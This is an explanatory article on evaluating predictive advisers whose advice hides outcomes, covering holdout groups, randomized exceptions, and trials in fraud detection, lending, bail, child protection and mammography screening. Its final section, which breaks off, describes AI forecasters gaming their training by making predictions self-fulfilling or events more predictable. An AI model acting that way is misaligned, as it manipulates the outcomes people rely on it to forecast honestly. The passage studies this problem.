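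Institutions can withhold advice in two ways. A hospital can set up a holdout group by picking patients at random and never scoring them, so their doctors decide on treatment as they would if the system didn't exist. A payments company can instead use random non-action, scoring every transaction but ignoring a small random share of its own warnings.

Random non-action wastes less effort than a holdout group on cases whose outcomes are already visible. Adviser A in the earlier example flagged 200 of 1,000 cases, so a holdout group of 100 would contain only about 20 cases that A would have flagged. The outcomes of the other 80 would be on record anyway. Ignoring a random tenth of A's warnings would also reveal the outcomes of 20 flagged cases, without withholding advice on any unflagged ones.

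However, random non-action works only if the score changes nothing for unflagged cases. That is reasonable for card payments, since an unflagged payment goes through. But a low score can reassure a doctor who would otherwise have prescribed a treatment, as in the pre-eclampsia example. The outcomes of unflagged patients then reflect the advice too, so random non-action can be used to estimate the risk under usual care only for flagged patients. Estimating it for every kind of patient requires a holdout group whose members get no score.

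### Leaving a tenth of the warnings unanswered

Advisers A and B flagged 200 and 400 cases. Each caught all 100 dangerous ones, and neither had a bad outcome on record. Suppose people don't act on a random tenth of each adviser's warnings. About 10 of A's 20 untreated cases go wrong, and about 10 of B's 40. The estimated precision is therefore 50% for A and 25% for B, which matches the true values.

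The samples are small, though. Wilson's method, a standard formula for confidence intervals, gives a 95% interval of 30% to 70% for A and 14% to 40% for B. The intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference could be due to chance, but here the direct comparison is also inconclusive, since the difference is 25 percentage points with a margin of error of 26. More batches would settle the question:

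| Warnings left unanswered | Interval for A | Interval for B | Difference, in points | Bad outcomes allowed per adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of one batch | 30% to 70% | 14% to 40% | 25 ± 26 | about 10 |
| A tenth of two batches | 35% to 65% | 17% to 35% | 25 ± 18 | about 20 |
| A tenth of five batches | 40% to 60% | 20% to 31% | 25 ± 11 | about 50 |

One batch results in about 10 bad outcomes for each adviser, all of which the intervention would have prevented. It also spares people about 10 needless interventions for A and 30 for B. Halving the margin of error requires roughly four times as many warnings that no one acts on, which means roughly four times as many bad outcomes.

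The same experiment can be used to estimate how many dangerous cases an adviser misses. The third adviser in the earlier example flagged 200 cases, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, but its record was consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 9% to 100%. If people don't act on a tenth of its warnings, about 8 of those 20 cases go wrong, which suggests that 80 of the 200 warnings were correct. Adding the 20 recorded misses gives 100 dangerous cases and a miss rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 31%.

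### Payments let through on purpose

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes how Stripe, which processes online card payments, checks its fraud model. The model scores every payment, and payments that score above a threshold, such as 50, are candidates for blocking. In Manapat's example, a new model trained after a year of blocking looks much worse than the old one, mainly because the blocking has changed the data.

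The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, the threshold for blocking, and the company lets 5,000 of those through. If 4,000 prove fraudulent, precision is 80%. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 of the 100,000, so the model flagged about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

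Letting through a flat 5% of the payments the model would otherwise block is expensive, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud. Stripe's improved method lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The system records each payment's score and its probability of being let through, so analysts can weight the outcomes correctly. They can use the same log to test any number of new models and thresholds. To illustrate the cost, Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately accepts $10,000 a month in fraud losses.

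Stripe rarely let through payments with the highest fraud scores. A payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left its 90-day monitoring window. Criminals also try the same card several times in a row, so the system has to make one random choice for the whole checkout session, not one for each attempt. Outcomes also arrive late, because a cardholder may take two months to dispute a charge.

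Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the model wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe can't calculate that figure from blocked payments alone, because they have no outcomes. The figure also differs from the model's precision, which is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and the model caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would still be legitimate.

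### Small random changes to every decision

Manapat credits the idea to a paper on advertising from Microsoft and Facebook, probably *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* by Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013). That paper describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where an ad appears above the search results only if its score exceeds a minimum. The researchers multiplied this minimum by a random number on every page in the experiment, rather than ignoring it on a few pages. The number averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers collected 22 million pages over five weeks.

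The researchers could then estimate the effect of a different minimum by giving more weight to the pages where the random changes had produced a minimum close to it. They checked this on a separate set of pages for which Bing had lowered the minimum by about 18%. Ad counts, clicks and revenue there closely matched the estimates. Compared with a control group without random changes, the experiment slightly increased the number of ads above the results but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

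The estimates became much less certain outside the range that the random numbers had covered. Bottou and colleagues therefore calculated separate intervals for the uncertainty from having too few pages and the uncertainty from having too little variation. Collecting more pages reduces only the first.

Their calculation also left out slow reactions. People who see too many irrelevant ads may learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine, and the clicks on a single page don't show that.

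### Loans granted without a score

Granting loans at random can do more harm than showing ads at random, because it can cost the lender money and leave the borrower in debt. Few lenders have tried it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one that did, the online lender Monedo, which approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper with the same sample, explains that these customers received loans without being scored. Of the random loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the customer fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of loans approved in the normal way.

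Elsewhere in their paper, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 and interest of about 17%, and in their main example the lender recovers half of what a defaulting customer owes. Under these assumptions, the random loans would have lost the lender about $160,000 in total, or $80 each.

In return, the sample provided a test of the statistical corrections that lenders use when they have no such data. The researchers estimated each model's performance from ordinary records and compared the estimate with its performance on the random loans:

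| How they estimated performance | Typical error in the AUC |
|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 |
| Accepted loans, reweighted to resemble all applicants | 0.128 |
| Accepted loans plus guessed outcomes for refused applicants | 0.011 |

Reweighting improved the estimates on two of the four measures, but not on the AUC. A doubly robust estimator, which couldn't estimate the AUC here, did worse than no correction on both measures it could handle. The third method in the table, the researchers' own, uses the scores of refused applicants to estimate how likely each was to repay. It worked for this lender but might not elsewhere, and without the random loans nobody could have known which correction to trust, even at this lender.

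The sample also showed that recording every refused application as bad is a mistake. A model trained that way had an AUC of 0.67 on the random loans, compared with 0.80 for a model trained without the refused applicants.

### Apple tasting

Machine learning researchers call learning "apple tasting" when only one of two decisions reveals the right answer. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains that a grower judges apples by their appearance and can find out whether one is bad only by tasting it, which makes it unsellable. Granting a loan is like tasting an apple, because the lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan.

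The formal version is a game with *T* rounds. In each round, the learner sees a case and predicts 0 or 1, but learns the true answer only after predicting 1. Regret is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in a given set. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a set of rules learnable if some method's expected regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average number of extra mistakes per round falls toward zero.

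A learner that always follows its current best guess can fail badly. Suppose a lender makes money on a certain kind of applicant if at least 60% repay, and 80% would. The chance that no more than two of the first five borrowers repay is 6%. If that happens, a lender that trusts its data will refuse all such applicants from then on and never discover its mistake. The opposite error corrects itself, because a lender that is too optimistic keeps granting loans and sees the defaults. Excessive caution therefore persists unless the lender deliberately grants some loans it would otherwise refuse.

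The exceptions don't always have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proved that any set of rules that can be learned in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every answer, can also be learned under apple tasting without randomness. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses which case to consider next. These results are about limiting mistakes over many rounds. A bank that wants to estimate the precision of its current warnings, without assuming anything about how outcomes depend on applicants' features, still needs to pick the exceptions at random.

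### How large should a holdout group be?

If a hospital's patients keep changing, old outcomes stop being useful, so the hospital has to keep withholding the advice from a few patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compared four strategies for this situation. They measured harm as the number of bad outcomes beyond those that would occur if doctors knew every patient's current risk under usual care.

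| Strategy | What the hospital does | Growth in harm with *N* patients |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Keeps the original score | At least in proportion to *N* |
| Naive update | Refits the score to patients whose care it influenced | At least in proportion to *N* |
| Alternative | Uses any other method whose error never disappears, however much data it has | At least in proportion to *N* |
| Holdout | Refits the score to randomly chosen patients who never received one | As little as *N*^(2/3) |

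If the number of patients, *N*, grows a thousandfold, harm grows at least a thousandfold under the first three strategies but can grow by as little as a hundredfold with holdout groups. The hospital must update the score more often as *N* grows to achieve this. On a fixed schedule, harm under the holdout strategy can also grow in proportion to *N*, because patients change between updates. Even then, total harm gets closer, in relative terms, to that of an imaginary "oracle" that learns the same outcomes without withholding the score from anyone. The other strategies always do worse than the oracle.

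Much of the argument depends on what belongs in the "alternative" category. A statistical correction belongs there only if some error remains however many records the hospital has. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider such error practically unavoidable without a holdout group, because records rarely show how a score influenced a decision. A hospital with unusually complete records might disagree without contradicting the theorem.

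The best size for the group balances the people left without a score against the quality of the next score:

total harm = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

Here *n* is the size of the holdout group, *k*₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. A larger group lowers *k*₂, but each additional person lowers it by less. In the standard case, where the harm from inaccurate scores is proportional to 1/*n*, the best *n* grows with the square root of *N*, so quadrupling the number of patients only doubles the size of the holdout group needed.

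The researchers applied this to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, in a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. If the hospital system refits the score every five years, *N* is 400,000. Their main method gave a best holdout size of 12,684 pregnancies, about 3% of the total, and a second method gave 13,313. They summarize the answer as around 10,000. They would hold these women out late in each five-year period so that the data are recent when the new model is introduced.

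The predicted risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% in the holdout group and 2.034% for women given the new score. The holdout group would therefore have about 41 more cases than if it had received the new score. The plan leads to 8,177 cases in total, compared with about 9,400 if nobody had a score. These figures are uncertain, partly because the researchers didn't have the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with more training. The standard error of the 2.354% is also about half the gap between the two risks.

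When in doubt, they advise erring toward a larger holdout group, since harm can rise faster when the group is too small. But small hospitals would have to withhold the advice from a large share of their patients. With 4,000 pregnancies instead of 400,000, the square-root rule gives a group a tenth as large, or about 1,300 women, which is nearly a third of the patients. Small hospitals would do better to share a holdout group if their patients are similar.

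### Why scored but untreated patients don't count

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why a hospital can't avoid all this by using patients who received a score but no treatment. Suppose 100 women have the same recorded features, but half of them look unwell to their doctor. The women who look unwell have an 80% risk without aspirin and a 50% risk with it, and the others have a 20% risk without it. Without a score, doctors give aspirin only to the women who look unwell.

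| Whose outcomes the hospital uses | Risk |
|---|---|
| Scored women who received no aspirin, all of whom look well | 20% |
| All the women, if none received aspirin | 50% |
| A holdout group under usual care | 35% |

The scored women who didn't receive aspirin look safe because the doctors treated everyone who looked unwell. Even a perfect correction for the doctors' choices would give the 50% risk women would face if no one received aspirin, not the 35% they face when doctors use their own judgment. A doctor can use the 35% to see how much risk remains after usual care and decide whether to do more.

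Doctors who never use the score can serve as a natural holdout group if they and their patients are typical. A deliberately chosen group can also fail, because doctors who have seen thousands of scores may learn which features raise them and apply that knowledge to held-out patients. The hospital can reduce this problem by assigning whole practices to the holdout group, so that no doctor treats patients both with and without scores.

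### When is it acceptable to withhold advice?

When a payments company randomly ignores advice to block a purchase, the purchase goes through and a merchant may end up paying for fraud. In a hospital, a random exception means withholding information that might keep a patient well, even though doctors are supposed to use everything they know for each patient, and patients reasonably expect them to.

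Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a holdout group. A holdout group confines the harm from missing or inaccurate advice mainly to its own members, while the other strategies give everyone a worse score. Held-out patients can still get every treatment their doctors would normally offer. In the pre-eclampsia plan, being held out raises a woman's risk by 0.32 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 310 women held out.

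*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with the holdout study but is more cautious. Clinical trials rely on equipoise, which is uncertainty about which treatment is better. A hospital that keeps a holdout group usually believes that the score helps, so it knowingly offers some patients less. If the score doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to use it. Equipoise exists mainly when a hospital first installs a score and nobody yet knows whether it helps, so a holdout group is easiest to justify then.

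Patients who consent differ from those who don't, so a model trained only on volunteers may be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing whole clinics at random treats all patients within a clinic alike, but it makes the quality of care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues conclude that only random selection without individual consent gives reliably representative data, but they warn that it could damage trust in the health system.

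They think a case can be made for a holdout group with one real model, SPARRA, but not with another, the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA predicts whether a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors receive new scores every month. The danger is rarely immediate, and doctors have plenty of other information. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients who may be close to death and too ill to consent. They argue that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

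That judgment assumes the alerts are useful. The evaluation by Kamran and colleagues found that the model's first version couldn't usefully rank patients before their doctors suspected sepsis. If so, withholding its alerts would have done patients little harm. But a hospital can't justify withholding alerts this way until it has evidence that they are poor, and once it does, it should stop relying on them for everyone.

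The reply also fails when patients aren't changing, because the original score stays accurate and a holdout group would harm people for no benefit. It fails too when leaving even one person without advice is unacceptable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede this, since their calculation assumes that the harm to a held-out patient is finite and can be weighed against the benefit to others. That assumption can be hard to defend for Adviser A's warnings, because each one that no one acts on has a 50% chance of being followed by a bad outcome that the intervention would have prevented. If that outcome is death, better data for future patients can't justify withholding the warning.

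## What does a randomized trial of the advice measure?

In a randomized trial of advice, researchers randomly choose the cases in which people see the advice and compare the outcomes with those of a holdout group, where people don't see it. The holdout group shows what happens without the advice, and the comparison shows whether the advice improves outcomes, which is usually what a hospital or court wants to know. But the result depends on how accurate the warnings are, how people respond to them and how well the intervention works, so researchers can learn much less from it about the adviser alone.

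Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients would have a bad outcome if nobody treated them, and that treatment prevents half of these events. Without advice, doctors already treat 40 of the 100, which leaves 80 bad outcomes. With advice they treat 60, which leaves 70. The effect is a product of three numbers:

fall in bad outcomes = share of patients in danger × rise in the share of them treated × share of events that treatment prevents

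= 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01.

The advice has led doctors to half as many patients again, yet the rate of bad outcomes has only fallen from 8% to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients, which here is about 11,000. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would detect the effect only about one time in seven.

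Schuler and colleagues describe a design for hospital alerts that can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The system scores everyone but suppresses the alerts in the control group, so researchers can compare only the flagged patients in each group. Suppose the system flags 200 of every 1,000 patients, including all 100 in danger, and the alerts reduce the rate of bad outcomes among flagged patients from 40% to 35%. The trial then needs about 1,500 flagged patients per group, or about 7,300 patients in total per group instead of 11,000. The patients whose alerts are suppressed also serve as a holdout group. Like random non-action, this design fails if the absence of an alert changes how doctors treat unflagged patients.

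### Why a trial may find no effect

Several different failures can produce the same null result:

| What happens | Patients in danger whom doctors treat, without and with advice | Events that treatment prevents | Bad outcomes per 1,000, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 40 and 60 | Half | 80 and 70 |
| Doctors ignore the warnings | 40 and 40 | Half | 80 and 80 |
| The warnings pick out the wrong patients | 40 and 40 | Half | 80 and 80 |
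| The treatment doesn't work | 40 and 60 | None | 100 and 100 |

Researchers can tell whether doctors ignored the warnings by comparing their decisions in the two groups. It is harder to tell whether the warnings were wrong or the treatment didn't work, because in both cases doctors change their decisions without changing the outcomes.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail, a sum that the person must deposit to be released. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings.

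*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45% avoided cash bail when officials saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But the share of people arrested for a new crime didn't change significantly (28% with the PSA and 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

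Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before trial, those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail barely affects behavior. They estimate that it would deter only about 5% of arrested people, while the rest would behave the same either way.

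These explanations partly support each other. High-scoring people received cash bail more often, which could have lowered their rate of missed court dates and made an accurate score look inaccurate. If bail deters almost no one from missing court, it can't have hidden much of the score's accuracy. More time in jail could still have hidden it by leaving high-scoring people fewer chances to miss court.

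The 5% figure also limits what any such trial could have found. If the PSA had led officials to require bail from an extra 13% of the people whom bail would deter, the rate of new crime would have fallen by 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.65 percentage points. Detecting a fall of that size from 27% would take more than 70,000 cases in each group. An analysis of the trial's interim data had 1,891 cases in total.

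Risk scores have changed little in other courts too. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* explains that judges often ignore the scores, so introducing them has done little to reduce money bail and detention. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research from several fields, concludes that judges who get help from AI tools set bail and sentences much as they did before, with small changes at best.

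### Separating the prediction from the treatment

Researchers can find out which part failed if they score people and also randomize the intervention. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes such a field trial. A model sorts people into high, medium and low risk tiers, and researchers randomly assign people in each tier to either outreach eligibility or the control group. The outreach team doesn't know anyone's tier, so it can't try harder with the people at highest risk. Researchers then follow everyone for a year.

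To illustrate with invented results:

| Risk tier | Jailed within a year, no outreach | Jailed within a year, outreach |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 12% | 8% |
| Low | 5% | 4% |

Without outreach, the rates differ across tiers in the order the model predicted, which shows that the model ranks people correctly. The difference between the columns shows that outreach works, and this difference is largest in the high-risk tier, so outreach helps high-risk people most.

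The design requires a team to help some low-risk people while leaving some high-risk people without help. That is easiest to defend when the team can't reach everyone. The design also doesn't show whether staff would act on the scores if they saw them, which a trial of access to advice does measure.

### Comparing errors that nobody can count

A trial can also show whether advice leads to fewer wrong decisions, even when many of the errors can't be observed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this and applies it to the Dane County interim data. A decision counts as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would offend without it, or releases someone who wouldn't offend without bail. An error is visible when someone released without bail is arrested again, but unnecessary bail can't be identified because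 nobody sees what the person would have done without it.

Suppose chance divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then arrested again | 150 | 135 |
| Released without bail, not arrested again | 600 | 595 |
| Required to pay cash bail | 250 | 270 |

Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble without bail. The judge released 600 of them without the score and 595 with it, so five more of them must have received unnecessary bail in the group with the score. The score caused these five errors and prevented 15 of the other kind, a net reduction of 10.

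The total number of errors remains unknown. Without the score, the judge made between 150 and 400 errors, because anywhere from none to all of the 250 people given bail might not have needed it. But the difference between the groups doesn't depend on how many of them needed it. It also doesn't depend on what unrecorded information the judge used, which is a major advantage over weighting existing records.

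The method also shows how the verdict on the score depends on how bad we consider each kind of error. If one unnecessary bail decision is as bad as ℓ missed offenders, using the score changes the total harm by −15 + 5ℓ, so it reduces harm if ℓ is below 3 and increases it if ℓ is above 3.

In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and 69.9% without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors of either kind.

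The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done if it had made the decisions alone, which no group in the trial tested. In the group without the score, the judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended bail and the judge didn't require it, so the records show how those people behaved without bail. In the other 89, the judge required bail against the PSA's recommendation, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved without it. The data give only a range for the PSA's errors, but in the sample as a whole that range was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did.

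Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge. It is much weaker than current models and received only the information that goes into the PSA, so the result is weak evidence of what AI could do now. But it shows that researchers can use an old trial to test an adviser that nobody consulted at the time.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision. A defendant who knew about a high score might behave differently because of it. This assumption may not hold in Dane County, where the court official, prosecutors and defense lawyers all saw the PSA.

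### When a correct decision prevents nothing

By this definition, requiring bail from someone who would offend without it is correct even if the person offends anyway. If bail deters about 5% of people while 27% are arrested again, most of these "correct" decisions prevent nothing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, therefore distinguish four kinds of defendants:

| Kind of defendant | Arrested again without bail? | Arrested again with bail? |
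|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Unpreventable | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash (bail makes things worse) | No | Yes |

An ordinary risk score can't distinguish preventable cases from unpreventable ones, because both have the same outcome without bail. A trial can't show which kind a particular person is either, since each person has only one recorded outcome. Imai and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning a separate loss to each possible outcome and adding the losses up, which lets them compare average results without knowing which kind each person is.

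They applied this to a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were harsher than the PSA. When they didn't see its recommendation, they required cash bail contrary to it in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they did. Whether this was an improvement depended on how much weight the researchers gave to different harms. The more harmful they considered bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better, but for many combinations of weights the results were inconclusive.

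Besides randomization, this comparison requires conditional exchangeability, which means the judges must not have acted on signs of risk that are missing from the records. That assumption is more plausible here than with most records because Utah judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including police officers' accounts of the arrests. Without a hearing, defendants were also very unlikely to know whether a judge had seen the score.

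### Better outcomes without following the score

A successful trial doesn't show that the predictions were right. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. Workers could see the scores for a random half of households. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022.

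An agency mostly discovers abuse in the families it investigates, so its own records would have left out many cases in other families. Grimon and Mills instead used hospital records from the whole state, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families. They combined six measures, such as admissions for injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.166 to about 0.13 per child, but this result was less certain (*p* = 0.068).

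These are effects of access to the tool, and workers didn't always use it. They mentioned the score in their notes on at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. If the tool had no effect when workers didn't look at it, its effect when they did was about 0.05/0.73, or 0.07 standard deviations.

The workers seem to have chosen better which children to investigate within each level of risk. They did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring children more often than before. Their notes suggest that the tool, which mainly summarized a family's history with the agency, left them more time to consider what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring investigations of high-scoring children would have worked less well than letting workers decide.

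So the tool may have helped without anyone following its predictions. A plain summary of each family's history might have done as much good, but no group in the trial received one. The evidence of benefit is also fairly thin. The researchers registered the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them, and a simple count of relevant hospital visits gave a weaker result (*p* = 0.10). New reports to the agency about the same children didn't fall significantly.

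### Cases, clinicians or hospitals

Researchers must also decide what to randomize. Randomizing individual patients is easiest, but the same doctor then sees the advice for some patients and not others. The doctor may learn from the advice and treat the control patients differently. In the opening example, suppose this learning raises the share of endangered control patients who receive treatment from 40% to 50%. The control group then has 75 bad outcomes per 1,000 instead of 80, so the trial measures only half the true effect. Detecting this smaller effect would take about 42,000 patients in each group.

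Raji and Liu (2025) show in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a randomized trial can underestimate or overestimate the effect of showing judges a score in every case. Judges who see a score in only half of their cases may ignore it to keep their decisions consistent, which would make the trial's estimate too low. But if judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, they may follow a smaller share when they see more of them, which would make the estimate too high.

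For example, suppose that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points:

| How judges react to more advice | Share followed, advice in half of cases | Share followed, advice in all cases | Effect measured in half of cases | Effect in full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They get used to it | 50% | 70% | 10 points | 14 points |
| They run out of capacity | 40% | 30% | 8 points | 6 points |

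Judges may also lose trust in a score as they see it make mistakes, although detention hides its false alarms from them.

Raji and Liu simulated these reactions with the Dane County data. Changing how they distributed the advice among simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white female defendants, but hardly at all for white men. Because they assumed the reactions instead of observing them, the simulation shows that the choice of design can matter, but not that it distorted the original trial's results. An earlier check of that trial had found no significant spillover between cases. Raji and Liu reply that the check only changed the order of the cases, which does not change a judge's average exposure to the score.

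Randomizing whole clinicians avoids mixing advice and no advice within one person's work. It costs statistical power, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between doctors. With 100 patients per doctor and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 2, so the trial in the opening example needs about 22,000 patients and 220 doctors in each group. Doctors can still discuss what they have learned with colleagues in the other group. Randomizing whole hospitals largely prevents that, but with 1,000 patients per hospital and the same ρ, the factor is 11, and each group needs about 120 hospitals.

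A stepped rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, introduces the advice at every hospital but in random order. This is easier to accept when everyone expects the advice to help. However, the periods with advice come later on average, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect. Suppose the advice does nothing, but outcomes are improving everywhere:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
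|---|---|---|---|
| First hospitals | 9%, no advice | 8%, advice | 7%, advice |
| Second hospitals | 9%, no advice | 8%, no advice | 7%, advice |

In period 2, hospitals with and without the advice both have an 8% rate of bad outcomes, so comparing them within that period shows no benefit. Averaging across periods gives 7.3% with advice and 8.7% without it, which wrongly makes the advice look beneficial. Even when hospitals are compared within the same period, staff who move between them can carry what they have learned to places that don't have the advice yet. Once the last hospital has switched, no comparison remains, so the trial can't show whether the advice keeps working.

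Spillover can also occur when the same people return during a trial. Grimon and Mills kept each household in its original group for the whole trial. An earlier child protection trial randomized teams by day, so the more often a family was reported, the more likely it was to have at least one decision made with the tool.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

Most medical prediction models never go through any of these trials. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. The types of study the review names for assessing a model's effect on care include before-and-after comparisons, prospective and retrospective studies, and pilots, but no randomized trials. Raji and Liu cite a 2022 survey that found 41 randomized trials of machine learning in healthcare, many of which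 followed reporting standards poorly.

One of the largest recent trials tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. The trial randomized 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

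Screening has an advantage over the sepsis and bail examples because many missed cancers are diagnosed later. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity (out of all screen-detected and interval cancers, the share that screening found) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI didn't cause more false alarms.

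These rates make it possible to work out the approximate number of cancers in each group:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 339 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 421 | 355 |

Screening with AI found about 77 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and that drop of 11 could easily be due to chance. Since the women were randomized, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. The other 66 or so could be slow-growing cancers that would later have caused symptoms or shown up at a screening. Some could also be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

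An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in these figures. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the additional detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.5%. Overdiagnosis doesn't lower specificity, because a biopsy confirms that the cancer is real. Doctors then treat it, so nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm untreated.

Some evidence suggests that AI also found dangerous cancers earlier. Epocrates reports that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types. That is hard to explain if all the extra detections were harmless.

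Longer follow-up could show how many of the extra cancers found with AI were overdiagnosed. If AI only found cancers earlier, the other group should catch up as its cancers grow and doctors diagnose them. If the AI group still had more cancers many years later, the difference would estimate the overdiagnosis that AI added. This would work only if the other women didn't start getting AI-supported screening in the meantime. The estimate would leave out overdiagnosis that occurs with both methods, because every woman in the trial was offered screening, and it couldn't identify which women had received treatment they didn't need.

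## Can an AI be trained to predict honestly when its answers change events?

Holdout groups and trials measure an existing adviser, but developers also use outcomes to train AI systems. An AI rewarded for matching what happened can earn the reward by working out what was going to happen anyway, or by giving an answer that helps make itself come true. Suppose investors trust an AI that forecasts share prices, and it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless by evening. Investors sell their shares, customers leave, the company goes bankrupt, and the forecast gets a perfect score.

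Tsoy and colleagues found that an answer can also score well by making events easier to predict. The unavoidable part of the squared error, risk × (1 − risk), falls by the same amount whether an answer moves a risk from 50% up to 90% or down to 10%.

AI safety researchers have studied this problem mostly for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers affect the world whenever people follow them, even though it looks safer than an AI that acts by itself. Training on old records doesn't directly reward influencing events, because no answer can change a record. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways such influence could arise anyway. A model may search for whichever answer would score best, or carry habits learned from old data into a setting where its answers affect the outcome. Competition can also favor influence. If a bank tries ten forecasting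 models for a year and keeps the most accurate one, it may be choosing a model that was accurate because its forecasts moved the market.

### A wrong answer that beats two correct ones

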